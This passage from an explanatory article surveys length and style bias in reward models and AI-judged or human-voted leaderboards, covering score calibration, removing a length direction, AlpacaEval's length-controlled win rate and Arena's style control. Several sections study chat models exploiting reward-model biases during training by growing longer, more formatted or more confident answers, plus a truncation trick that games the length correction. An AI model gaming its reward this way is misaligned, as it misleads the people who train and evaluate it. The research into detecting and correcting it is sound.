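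The researchers then used these reward models to train chat models. Llama 3 8B already used a lot of bold text and lists, and DPO increased both with every reward model, including the one whose data contained no formatting. The strongest effects came from methods that repeatedly score new answers during training, because the model can keep learning which answers score well, which it can't do with a fixed set of answers. When DPO generated new pairs in three rounds, the chat model used about as much formatting after 20,000 prompts as it did after single-round DPO with 60,000, and the amount kept rising. PPO also produced more formatting than single-round DPO.

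Deleting every pair with formatted answers removed 57% of the data, and the reward model's accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Training a reward model with two outputs worked better. The sum of the outputs has to predict the judges' preferences, but training pushes the first to follow the amount of formatting and the second to be unrelated to it. The developer then uses only the second output. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, while accuracy on difficult chat comparisons rose slightly, from 71.4% to 72.8%.

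### Correcting the scores afterward

Retraining a reward model takes time and data, so some researchers try to correct its scores instead. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) proposes fitting a smooth curve of score against length to a large set of answers that the reward model has already scored. The curve's value at each answer's length is then subtracted from that answer's score. Suppose answers of about 400 words score 2.0 on average and answers of about 200 words score 1.2. A 400-word answer that scores 2.1 is 0.1 above the average for its length, while a 200-word answer that scores 1.5 is 0.3 above, so the shorter answer wins after calibration even though its original score was lower.

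The correction raised average accuracy by 3.11 percentage points across 33 reward models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners. A simple penalty of 0.001 per character raised it by 2.18 points, but this penalty is harder to set because reward models use different scales. When Huang and colleagues used these reward models to rank chat models, the same penalty had no effect with one reward model and made the ranking from another less accurate.

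Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to choose pairs for DPO. The table shows the results with one of their two reward models. The win rates are AlpacaEval's length-controlled ones.

| Scores used for DPO | Llama 3 8B win rate | Characters | Gemma 2 9B win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 23.9% | 1,967 | 47.0% | 1,521 |
| Original | 41.8% | 2,404 | 62.8% | 2,365 |
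| With length penalty | 50.0% | 1,989 | 67.5% | 1,491 |
| Calibrated | 51.4% | 1,867 | 69.5% | 1,798 |

DPO raised the win rates substantially even with the original scores, so by this estimate much of the improvement wasn't due to length. Controlling length raised them further, and the simple penalty accounted for most of that further gain. The penalty did not cause the collapse that Li, Lou and colleagues saw with subtracted penalties, probably because DPO here used a fixed set of answers, so the model couldn't keep increasing its reward by producing shorter ones.

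The models improved less than the win rates suggest. Their averages on eight standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following fell after DPO, though by less with the calibrated scores than with the original ones. Llama's average fell from 62.7 to 60.5 with the original scores and to 61.9 with the calibrated ones. Gemma's fell from 63.7 to 58.9 and 60.8, respectively.

Calibration also makes the strong assumption that long and short answers are equally good on average. If longer answers are better because they contain more useful information, subtracting the curve removes credit they deserve. Huang and colleagues allow for this with a setting that subtracts only part of the curve. But a developer can't tell from the scores how much of the curve is bias, and would need other evidence to choose the setting.

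### Removing a length direction

Instead of adjusting the final score, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, change what the reward model calculates on the way to it. Before it gives a score, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers. Fein and colleagues collected these lists for short and wordy versions of correct answers to school math problems. The difference between the two averages gives a direction p that corresponds to wordiness. For any new answer with the list h, they remove the part that lies along this direction:

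corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The reward model then calculates its score from the corrected list. This requires no retraining and no assumption about the shape of the relationship between length and score.

Math problems can test whether the correction works, because an answer can be made longer without becoming more or less correct. The short correct answers averaged 171 words and the wordy ones 477. An unbiased reward model should prefer either version to a wrong answer equally often. An older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct answer much more often when it was wordy. Several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to eliminate length bias, chose it less often when it was wordy and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above it. Removing the wordiness direction reduced both kinds of error, and accuracy on a broader test fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

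One of those newer models, the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, was the reward model when GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers. It penalized wordy math solutions, yet its scores rose somewhat with length on a broad set of prompts. A reward model's length bias evidently depends on the task, so a test on one kind of prompt may not show even the direction of the bias on another.

Fein and colleagues also used the corrected reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to each prompt. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval improved for four of the five reward models, and average accuracy on math problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method works less well for more complicated biases. Reward models tend to favor answers that agree with the user, but removing a direction for agreement made them less likely to accept suggestions, both correct and incorrect.

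### When one bias replaces another

A reward model usually has several biases, and reducing the reward for exploiting one doesn't reduce it for the others. Lamparth and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind the length-direction method, call this problem reward bias substitution. They demonstrated it by training Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model and subtracting a penalty for every token. They used three penalty strengths, including zero, and repeated each run four times.

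With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, didn't change. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was correct. Measuring only length and MMLU accuracy would have missed these problems. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the changes.

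Confidence plausibly rose because leaving out phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" both reduces the length penalty and tends to raise the reward model's score. When Fein and colleagues added such a phrase to correct answers, reward models' accuracy in choosing them fell by an average of 22.6%. This incentive doesn't explain why the trained model became less accurate. One possible cause is that a model that writes less also works less out before it answers. The length-penalty experiment used one small model and one reward model, so it shows that substitution can happen but doesn't show how common it is.

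Other traits may be linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people who had described a personal conflict in which other readers considered them at fault. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could in principle encourage flattery. In the GRPO experiment, however, the penalty had no clear effect on how often the model gave in to users.

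Substitution is hard to detect because researchers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, while a chat model in training writes new ones. According to the formula for the ideal result of training, the new answers depend on the starting model as well as on the scores. Lamparth and colleagues proved that researchers can't determine the outcome from a fixed collection. They constructed four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, but different starting models. In one, training truly improved the chat model, with no side effects. In another, it improved the model but also strengthened a different bias. In the other two, the model got worse, once because another bias took over and once because the correction had removed something useful. Any measure computed on the test answers would be identical in all four cases, even if it used the true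 quality of each answer.

Lamparth and colleagues applied the calibration method of Huang and colleagues to five reward models and used each to choose the best of several answers. Across all AlpacaEval prompts together, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model chooses among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newer models now favored shorter answers. For three of those four, the correlation was stronger than before calibration. Length-controlled win rates fell for two reward models and rose for two others.

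Researchers can distinguish the four outcomes by measuring the chat model's own answers after training, provided they also track other traits that might change. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more starting models. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. Five showed real performance getting worse in at least one setting, though in two cases this appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Twelve found that a chat model's answers improved with the correction but didn't report the other traits. The remaining thirteen didn't measure whether the answers improved.

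The 30 corrections may still have worked, and the twelve improvements may well be real and free of side effects. The standard is impossible to meet completely, since no list of traits covers everything a model might exploit. But confidence is easy to measure, and none of the surveyed works measured it in the trained models' answers. The main chat results for GR3, which appeared in March 2026, likewise consist of scores and lengths, so they don't show whether those models became more confident or more agreeable.

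Substitution also complicates comparisons between two versions of a model. If a developer trains the new version with a length penalty, its answers may win more often than the old version's because they sound more certain, even though they aren't longer. Style control would attribute that advantage to better content, because its features don't measure confidence.

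## Length-controlled win rates from AI judges

Dubois and colleagues kept AlpacaEval's verdicts and corrected the win rate afterward, rather than looking for an AI judge without verbosity bias. Their regression estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. GPT-4 Turbo, which was both the baseline and the judge, is now several generations old, so the original leaderboard provides little information about current models, but researchers still use the method.

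### The three terms of the regression

For each prompt, the regression predicts the log-odds that the judge will prefer the tested model's answer to the baseline's. It adds up three terms:

model term = θ(tested) − θ(baseline)

length term = φ × tanh(d / s)

prompt term = (ψ(tested) − ψ(baseline)) × γ

The model term is a difference in general strength, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and is the same for every prompt.

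In the length term, d is the length of the tested answer minus the length of the baseline's answer, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. It turns a difference of one standard deviation into 0.76, two into 0.96 and three into 0.995, so the third standard deviation of extra length adds only about 0.03. Dubois and colleagues chose this shape because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns. The coefficient φ measures how closely the verdicts on a particular model follow length.

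In the prompt term, γ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and ψ reflects how much a model's results depend on that difficulty. The baseline might be much better at coding than at other tasks, for example. The tested model doesn't affect γ, so including γ makes the estimates more precise without removing any of the model's own effect. Including it also partly protects against confounding by prompt type, but one number per prompt can't capture a strength that only one model has.

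Dubois and colleagues first fitted the regression to more than 120 models together to estimate γ for each of the 805 prompts. They then held γ fixed and estimated the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores.

### Setting the length term to zero

To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues drop the length term and average the predictions over all prompts:

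corrected win rate = average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(model term + prompt term)))

In an invented example, the model term is −0.30, the prompt term is 0.10 and φ is 0.6. The tested answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, so the length term is 0.6 × 0.76, or 0.46. The log-odds are then 0.26, which gives the tested model a 56% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.20 and the chance is 45%. The result estimates the controlled direct effect, provided the regression leaves out no important confounder.

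The corrected figure keeps two properties of a win rate. When the baseline is compared with itself, both sides have the same coefficients and the length difference is zero, so every term is zero and the result is 50%. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term, including the length term, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), so their corrected win rates still add up to 100%.

Simpler corrections can break this symmetry. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons with answers twice as long as the baseline's, and an analyst divides each win rate by relative length. The model's score falls to 30% while the baseline's rises from 40% to 80%, so the two add up to 110% instead of 100%.

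### Asking for brief or detailed answers

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction on several models, using instructions to be concise or detailed. With these instructions, GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its corrected win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The table shows each win rate before and after the correction.

| Model | Concise answers | Standard answers | Detailed answers |
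|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% → 15.8% | 9.2% → 19.3% | 12.8% → 22.0% |

The length correction worked relatively well for GPT-4 Turbo, reducing the gap in log-odds between its concise and detailed answers by 78%. It reduced Claude 2.1's gap by only 42%, and a developer could still have raised that model's corrected score by five points just by asking it for more detail.

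Some of the remaining variation is probably appropriate, because a good correction should still lower the score of a concise answer that leaves out useful content. GPT-4 Turbo's corrected score fell by 8.1 points when its answers were concise and rose by only 1.6 when they were detailed, which would make sense if the concise answers lost content and the detailed ones gained little besides length. But nobody measured the content of these answers separately, so we can't tell how much variation an ideal correction would have left.

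The correction also reordered the leaderboard. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers averaged 1,388 characters, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. A Mistral model that Snorkel AI had trained with DPO averaged 2,616 characters and fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The models that fell furthest in rank were open models that had gone through preference training. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models exploiting AlpacaEval's length bias. The developers may not have intended this, since preference training often lengthens answers.

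### Agreement with Arena's ranking

Across 38 models on both leaderboards, the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, from 0.94 to 0.98. The typical (root-mean-square) difference between a model's two ranks fell from about 3.8 places to 2.2. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, which is suggestive but misses the usual 5% threshold.

Correlations this high are also easier to get when models differ widely in strength. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, compared seven newer AI judges with human votes on 20 models and found rank correlations of only 0.67 to 0.78. They attribute the lower correlations to their models being stronger and much more closely matched.

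A more basic problem is that length also influenced the human votes. If Arena's voters reward length, a ranking that ignored length entirely should agree with theirs less than one that shares some of their bias. The higher correlation therefore suggests that GPT-4 Turbo, or the models tuned to score well with it, gave length more weight than Arena's voters did, but it doesn't show that the corrected ranking better reflects the quality of the content.

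*RSI Arena* (2026) shows how the problem can arise with newer models. Ratings of ten models, based on 795 human votes, correlated at 0.95 with the models' scores on WildBench, a benchmark on which an AI judge rates chat answers, but also at 0.78 with the models' median answer length. The better models may have written more, or people and AI judges may both have favored longer answers. Agreement between human and AI rankings can't distinguish these explanations.

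### Truncating answers to exploit the correction

A developer can exploit the length correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The truncated answers almost always lost, so the raw win rate was 3.7%. But because short answers lost and answers of equal length won, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length.

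To limit this, Dubois and colleagues penalized large values of φ when fitting the regression. The regression then attributes poor results mainly to the model term, and the length term accounts only for what remains. The penalty had almost no effect on ordinary models and lowered the manipulated score to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the raw win rate. It therefore helps to publish both figures.

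A milder version could happen by accident if a model replies in one line when it can't do a task and writes a full answer when it can. Its short answers would lose because they failed, but the regression would attribute some of those losses to length and make the model look better than it is.

The penalty on φ could also make the correction too small for a model whose answers are always much longer than the baseline's. The model's length term would be nearly the same on every prompt, so the regression could hardly distinguish it from the model term. Because of the penalty, the regression would then assign most of the advantage from length to the model term, counting it as strength.

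Dubois and colleagues tried two other corrections. A length-balanced win rate averages the results for answers longer than the baseline's with the results for shorter ones. A length-normalized win rate divides the raw figure by a function of the average length difference. The table compares them by how many points the truncation attack gained, how much scores varied between concise, standard and detailed answers, and how well they correlated with Arena.

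| Method | Gain from truncation | Variation with instructions | Correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

The length-balanced version is easy to exploit because a few excellent long answers can determine half the score. The length-normalized version was the most robust to truncation, but it lacks the symmetry of a win rate.

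### Matching lengths before judging

Hu and colleagues' method, AdapAlpaca, controls for length without a regression by pairing each tested answer with a baseline answer from the same 200-word band. For three kinds of answers, the win rates from the AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo, were 3.5 to 5.2 points above those from human judges with AlpacaEval's ordinary baseline, but within 1.1 points of them with matched baselines.

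Length-controlled win rates and win rates against length-matched baselines can lead to different conclusions about whether answers improved at all. A prompt that told GPT-4 Turbo to be detailed, relevant and logical raised its raw win rate from 50% to 70.2%. Its length-controlled win rate was 49.4%, which implies that the whole gain came from length, but its win rate against the length-matched baselines was 57.8%.

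The regression may have overcorrected, or the matched baselines, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote to a word limit, may have been weak. Human judges preferred the new answers to the matched baselines 58.9% of the time, but they saw the same baselines, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right.

Hu and colleagues also used AdapAlpaca to check how much DPO improved TÜLU 2 models of three sizes. DPO had lengthened their answers by around 40%. The last column, calculated from their win rates, shows how much of the gain in log-odds remained with matched baselines.

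| Model size | Ordinary baseline, before and after DPO | Matched baseline, before and after DPO | Share of gain remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% | 53% |
| 13B | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% | 56% |
| 70B | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% | 67% |

By this measure, more than half of the improvement was not due to length. But matching is only approximate, because two answers in the same band can differ by up to 200 words. It also requires new verdicts, while a regression can correct existing ones.

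### Which benchmarks use a correction now

Corrections for length are still used, but many AI-judged benchmarks lack them. Lushtaku and colleagues list the original protocols of six benchmark versions, and only two include a correction. AlpacaEval uses a length-controlled win rate, and Arena-Hard v2.0 uses style control for length and markdown. The first version of Arena-Hard had no correction. Yorke (2026) reports in *Behind Aggregate Scores* that Arena-Hard's documentation still lists style control as part of the official configuration.

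Papers differ in which judge they use and whether they control for length or style. *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps AlpacaEval's length control but replaces the judge with GPT-4.1, which it describes as more reliable and about 90% cheaper, so its scores are not comparable with those on the original leaderboard. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports both raw and length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval but only a raw win rate for Arena-Hard. *SP^2DPO* (2026) also uses a raw win rate for Arena-Hard. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports Arena-Hard v2.0 scores with and without style control.

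Choosing between raw and length-controlled win rates can change a paper's conclusion. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) found that most of the training methods it compared raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate, but many lowered the length-controlled one.

Length control also matters for comparisons between recent models. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, used raw AlpacaEval win rates because the study measured how often judges change their verdicts on a rerun, and correcting for length afterward doesn't affect that. All three judges with AlpacaEval results ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. Ayyagari then controlled for length in two ways, by using only prompts where the tested answer was within 25% of the baseline's length and by fitting a logistic regression. With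 these controls, the winner depended on the judge and the method. Qwen3-Next-80B still beat the larger Qwen3-235B under both controls, although Qwen3-Next-80B wrote longer answers.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, chose not to use Arena-Hard's style control because they couldn't reproduce its scores. Arena-Hard's official code estimates the style coefficients from whatever model verdicts are stored on the user's computer, so two people can get different scores for the same answers. AlpacaEval avoids this by fitting each model separately.

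| Model | Official score with style control | Local score with style control | Score without style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.0 | 50.1 | 48.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5 | 35.6 | 38.1 |

For QwQ-32B, style control raised the score by 5.4 points with the official set of verdicts and lowered it by 2.5 with the local one. This is an argument for publishing the coefficients or the set of verdicts behind them, not for ignoring style. Lushtaku and colleagues dropped both corrections in their own runs for a different reason. They wanted to compare judges and benchmarks under a common protocol, so they replaced the original protocols with one in which the judge scores each answer from 0 to 10.

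Small differences are unreliable even with a reproducible length correction. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports that QGLAS, a new training method, scored 20.40 on Arena-Hard v2.0's hard prompts without length control and 17.30 with it. With length control, QGLAS led GRLC, a competing method, by 0.37 points. Yorke had the same judge, GPT-4.1, reassess another model's answers to the same prompts without changing anything, and the raw score moved by up to 1.2 points between runs. That model scored near 50%, where scores vary more than they do near 17%, but a lead of 0.37 points could still easily be due to chance.

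Corrected scores also can't show whether two judges weight style differently. Yorke tried to find out whether style explained why different judges scored the same answers differently. If the coefficients stay fixed, the correction subtracts the same amount from both judges' scores, because the answers are the same, so the difference between the judges doesn't change. If the analyst estimates new coefficients for each judge, they reflect how that judge weights length and formatting. The corrected scores may then be closer together, but the change doesn't isolate the effect of style.

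## Style-adjusted rankings from public votes

In August 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, tied for sixth place on Chatbot Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's best model. That didn't match many users' experience. Li and colleagues suspected that presentation was part of the reason and introduced style control, which corrects human votes for length and formatting. AlpacaEval's length control corrects an AI judge's verdicts for length alone.

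### The regression with style terms

Arena's ordinary regression explains each vote by the difference between two models' strengths. Style control adds a term for each of the four style features:

log-odds of a win for A = a − b + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models. The z's are the differences between their answers in length, headings, bold phrases and lists, and the c's measure how strongly each difference is associated with votes. The regression estimates the strengths and the c's together. When two answers match on all four features, every style term is zero, so a − b is the estimated lead at equal style. The style-controlled scores are these strengths converted to Arena's usual scale.

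The regression can separate a model's strength from its tendency to write long answers because lengths vary from prompt to prompt. If model A usually writes more than model B, but wins less often when their answers are about equally long, the regression will attribute part of A's success to length. Relying on this variation also leaves the regression open to confounding by prompt type. Arena can't estimate a difficulty term for every prompt, as AlpacaEval does, because visitors write their own prompts.

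AlpacaEval also estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, while Arena uses one set of coefficients for all models. Sharing coefficients makes it harder to carry out the kind of manipulation that Dubois and colleagues tried with truncated answers, because one model's battles have little influence on a coefficient that hundreds of models share. But a model whose long answers are full of useful detail gets the same deduction as one that pads its answers.

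### Why the differences are relative

For each feature, Li and colleagues divide the difference between the answers by their sum:

relative difference = (A − B) / (A + B)

The length value depends only on the ratio of the two answers' lengths. An answer twice as long as the other gets 0.33, one four times as long gets 0.60, and one eight times as long gets 0.78, so each further doubling adds less. Swapping the answers changes only the sign.

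AlpacaEval's formula also has diminishing returns, but it uses the absolute difference in length. A relative measure suits Arena better because Arena's prompts range from one-line questions to requests for whole programs.

The formula is less suitable for markdown, where the counts are often small. One heading against none and ten against none both give 1, the maximum, but eleven against ten gives 0.05. If neither answer has a heading, the formula divides zero by zero, so the program needs a separate rule for that case. A crude measure of formatting tends to produce a small coefficient even when readers care about formatting.

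### The coefficients of August 2024

Li and colleagues normalize the relative differences to make the coefficients comparable. The original version of their analysis, LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, reports three regressions, one with all four features and two with only some of them.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
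| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalizing means dividing by the standard deviation, each coefficient is the change in log-odds for one standard deviation. For length, exp(0.249) is 1.28, so an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, in relative terms, would have 28% higher odds of winning. Between two equally strong models, that would be a win rate of 56%. On Arena's scale, the length effect would be 400 × 0.249 / ln 10, or about 43 points, compared with about 5 for lists, 4 for headings and 3 for bold text.

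Leaving length out of the regression multiplies the coefficient for lists by 3.6, the one for bold text by 2.9, and the one for headings by 1.8. Long answers tend to contain more lists, headings and bold text, so the regression attributes to markdown votes that length predicts better. Leaving out markdown raises the length coefficient only from 0.249 to 0.267. Li and colleagues conclude that length is the dominant style factor and that markdown effects are "second order".

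That conclusion identifies which features predict votes but doesn't establish what voters like. When Bharadwaj and colleagues held content roughly fixed, people liked lists and disliked extra words, nearly the opposite of the pattern in Arena's coefficients. If longer answers on Arena usually contain more information, some of the 43 points reflect content. Li and colleagues caution that their analysis is observational.

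### How the ranking changed

The adjustment changed some models' ranks substantially. The table shows ranks across all prompts under each version of the regression. It also shows the change in rank on "hard prompts", a category of more demanding requests, when the regression includes both length and markdown.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
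| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 → 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

Five models tied for sixth place before the adjustment but ranged from 4th to 18th afterward, so they had differed greatly in style despite the tie. GPT-4o-mini went from one place behind the full-size GPT-4o of May 2024 to nine places behind it. The leader stayed first, so its style can't have been the only thing keeping it there.

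Claude 3 Opus gained only two places when the regression controlled for length, but eight when it controlled for markdown instead. A model's adjustment depends on the style of its responses as well as on the coefficients, so a model with very plain formatting can gain a lot from markdown control even though the markdown coefficients are smaller than the length coefficient. Adding length to the markdown regression lowered Claude 3 Opus from 8th to 10th, because it shrinks the markdown coefficients and therefore the correction for plain formatting.

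These are changes in rank, which depend on how close the models' scores are. Grok-2-mini's fall of twelve places could reflect a modest loss of points if many models had similar scores. A model can also rise without any change in its own estimated strength if the models above it lose points for their style.

### Adding tone and emoji

By 2025, newer models seemed more emotionally expressive, and Arena's researchers wanted to know whether this was helping those models. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the emoji count and tone of each model's replies to the regression. They instructed Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the topic.

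| Feature | Coefficient with length and markdown | Coefficient without them |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |

Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238, close to its value eight months earlier. Emoji made almost no difference. Positive tones were associated with more wins and neutral ones with fewer, but the tone coefficients shrank by roughly a third to a half when the regression included length and markdown. Cheerful answers were evidently also longer or more heavily formatted, which explains some of their apparent appeal.

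Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, which makes tone look more important. But these win rates don't adjust for anything else, so they also reflect which models write cheerfully and how long their answers are. A win rate of 64% also can't be compared directly with a coefficient of 0.0285 if the tone features are on a standardized scale, as the other features appear to be.

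Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen, Chiang and colleagues suggest that some visitors ask for negativity, with prompts such as "Roast me". If so, a model that replies with a harsh joke has followed the instructions better than one that politely declines, and treating tone as only style would remove credit for doing so. The same problem arises when someone asks for encouragement.

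With the extended controls, Claude 3.7 rose noticeably, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell. Chen, Chiang and colleagues repeat the earlier caveat about observational data, since a positive tone may correlate with better answers.

### Loading time on SEAL Showdown

SEAL Showdown, a ranking by the data company Scale AI, collects votes from people who use Scale's chat application for ordinary conversations. The application occasionally asks them to compare the model they are using with another model. Both answers stream at the same time, and the model names appear only after the vote. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a regression with terms for response length, the number of markdown elements, loading time and whether a model was already part of the conversation.

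The length term uses the absolute difference in tokens. The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the right-hand one, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. If position made no difference, the longer answer won 67% of such comparisons, lost 20% and tied 13%. These are raw figures, so part of the gap may come from better models writing longer answers.

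Scale AI reports the ranks with each control separately and with all three together.

| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
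| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from length control. The style-adjusted rank of OpenAI's o3 depended on which features counted as style. O3 often returned text without markdown, which Scale displayed unchanged, and controlling for markdown raised it from 9th to 5th. Controlling for length or loading time instead lowered it to 10th or 11th, and controlling for all three left it in 9th.

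Loading time is the most debatable of the three controls. Slower answers won more often, and Scale AI suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought. Chen, Zhu and Zheng's analysis of French votes makes this less likely, because delays caused by busy providers gave at most a small advantage. Scale AI leaves open the possibility that slower answers win because of something else that accompanies the delay. A model that reasons before it replies takes longer and may also reply better, and in Scale's data the thinking versions of Claude did better than the ordinary ones on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time would then remove some of the benefit of reasoning, which is a matter of content rather than style. This control lowered the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th, although the final ranking with all three controls put it 3rd.

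### The ranking that Arena shows in late 2026

Arena didn't label the scores on the text leaderboard it posted on November 22, 2026 as adjusted or unadjusted. The best evidence that they are style-controlled is the August 26, 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena wrote there that style affects votes differently for web search than for ordinary chat, so the search leaderboard would default to "ordinary Bradley-Terry" while Arena studied the difference. Arena would have had little reason to make this exception if the text leaderboard already used the ordinary method by default. Arena didn't announce a return to unadjusted text scores in any changelog entry up to October 26, 2026.

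A 2026 discussion on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, gives a weaker hint. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti pointed out that Gemini 3.5 Flash was in the top ten on Arena's site but missing from Arena's style-controlled data. An Arena employee updated the data by hand and promised to look into the automatic updates. The user evidently expected the site to match the style-controlled ranking, and the employee didn't correct this.

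The date of the switch is harder to establish. Style control began in August 2024 as a separate view of the ranking. When the site relaunched in May 2025, LMArena mentioned it as a feature without calling it the default. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the changelog has covered all updates to the leaderboard's methodology since July 2025. Its first entry is from July 14, and no entry mentions the switch. The switch therefore most likely happened between August 2024 and mid-July 2025, unless Arena didn't count a new default as a change in methodology.

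Arena's documentation is also vague about which features style control currently uses. The Arena FAQ explains that the site chose Bradley-Terry partly because it is easy to extend with additional features, "which we use for style control", but doesn't list them. The 140,000 conversations that LMArena (2025) released in July 2025 came with token and markdown counts for style control, which fits the original four features. According to the sentiment analysis in April, tone would be added to every leaderboard category, but the July description doesn't mention it. The current ranking probably adjusts only for length and markdown.

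Arena has since used the same technique to adjust for two biases unrelated to style. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it started counting those votes. Visitors in these battles favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier answers. Arena added a term for each bias to the regressions for text, images, search and documents. The 2025 data had shown signs of the second bias. Gemini models did worse later in a conversation, but the drop was smaller when another Gemini model had written the previous answer. Gemini models may have been better at building on each other's answers, or visitors may have wanted the rest of the conversation to resemble the answer they had just chosen.

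The leaderboard gives one score per model, so it doesn't show how far the current top models would move without style control. Readers can make that comparison using a public dataset in which Arena publishes its text, image, search and document rankings, including past versions, both with and without style control. The code is also public, and Arena provides a worked example of the style-controlled ranking, which others could refit with different features on the votes it has released.

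The older coefficients give a rough sense of how much length can affect rankings. At the 2024 coefficient, a model whose answers were on average a third of a standard deviation longer than its rivals' would gain about 14 points from length in an unadjusted ranking, twice the 7 points that separated the top two models in November 2026. LMArena found the style coefficients fairly stable between April and July 2025, but today's leading models were released later, and voters may respond differently to length when every answer is already long.

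## Whether adjusted rankings track ability better

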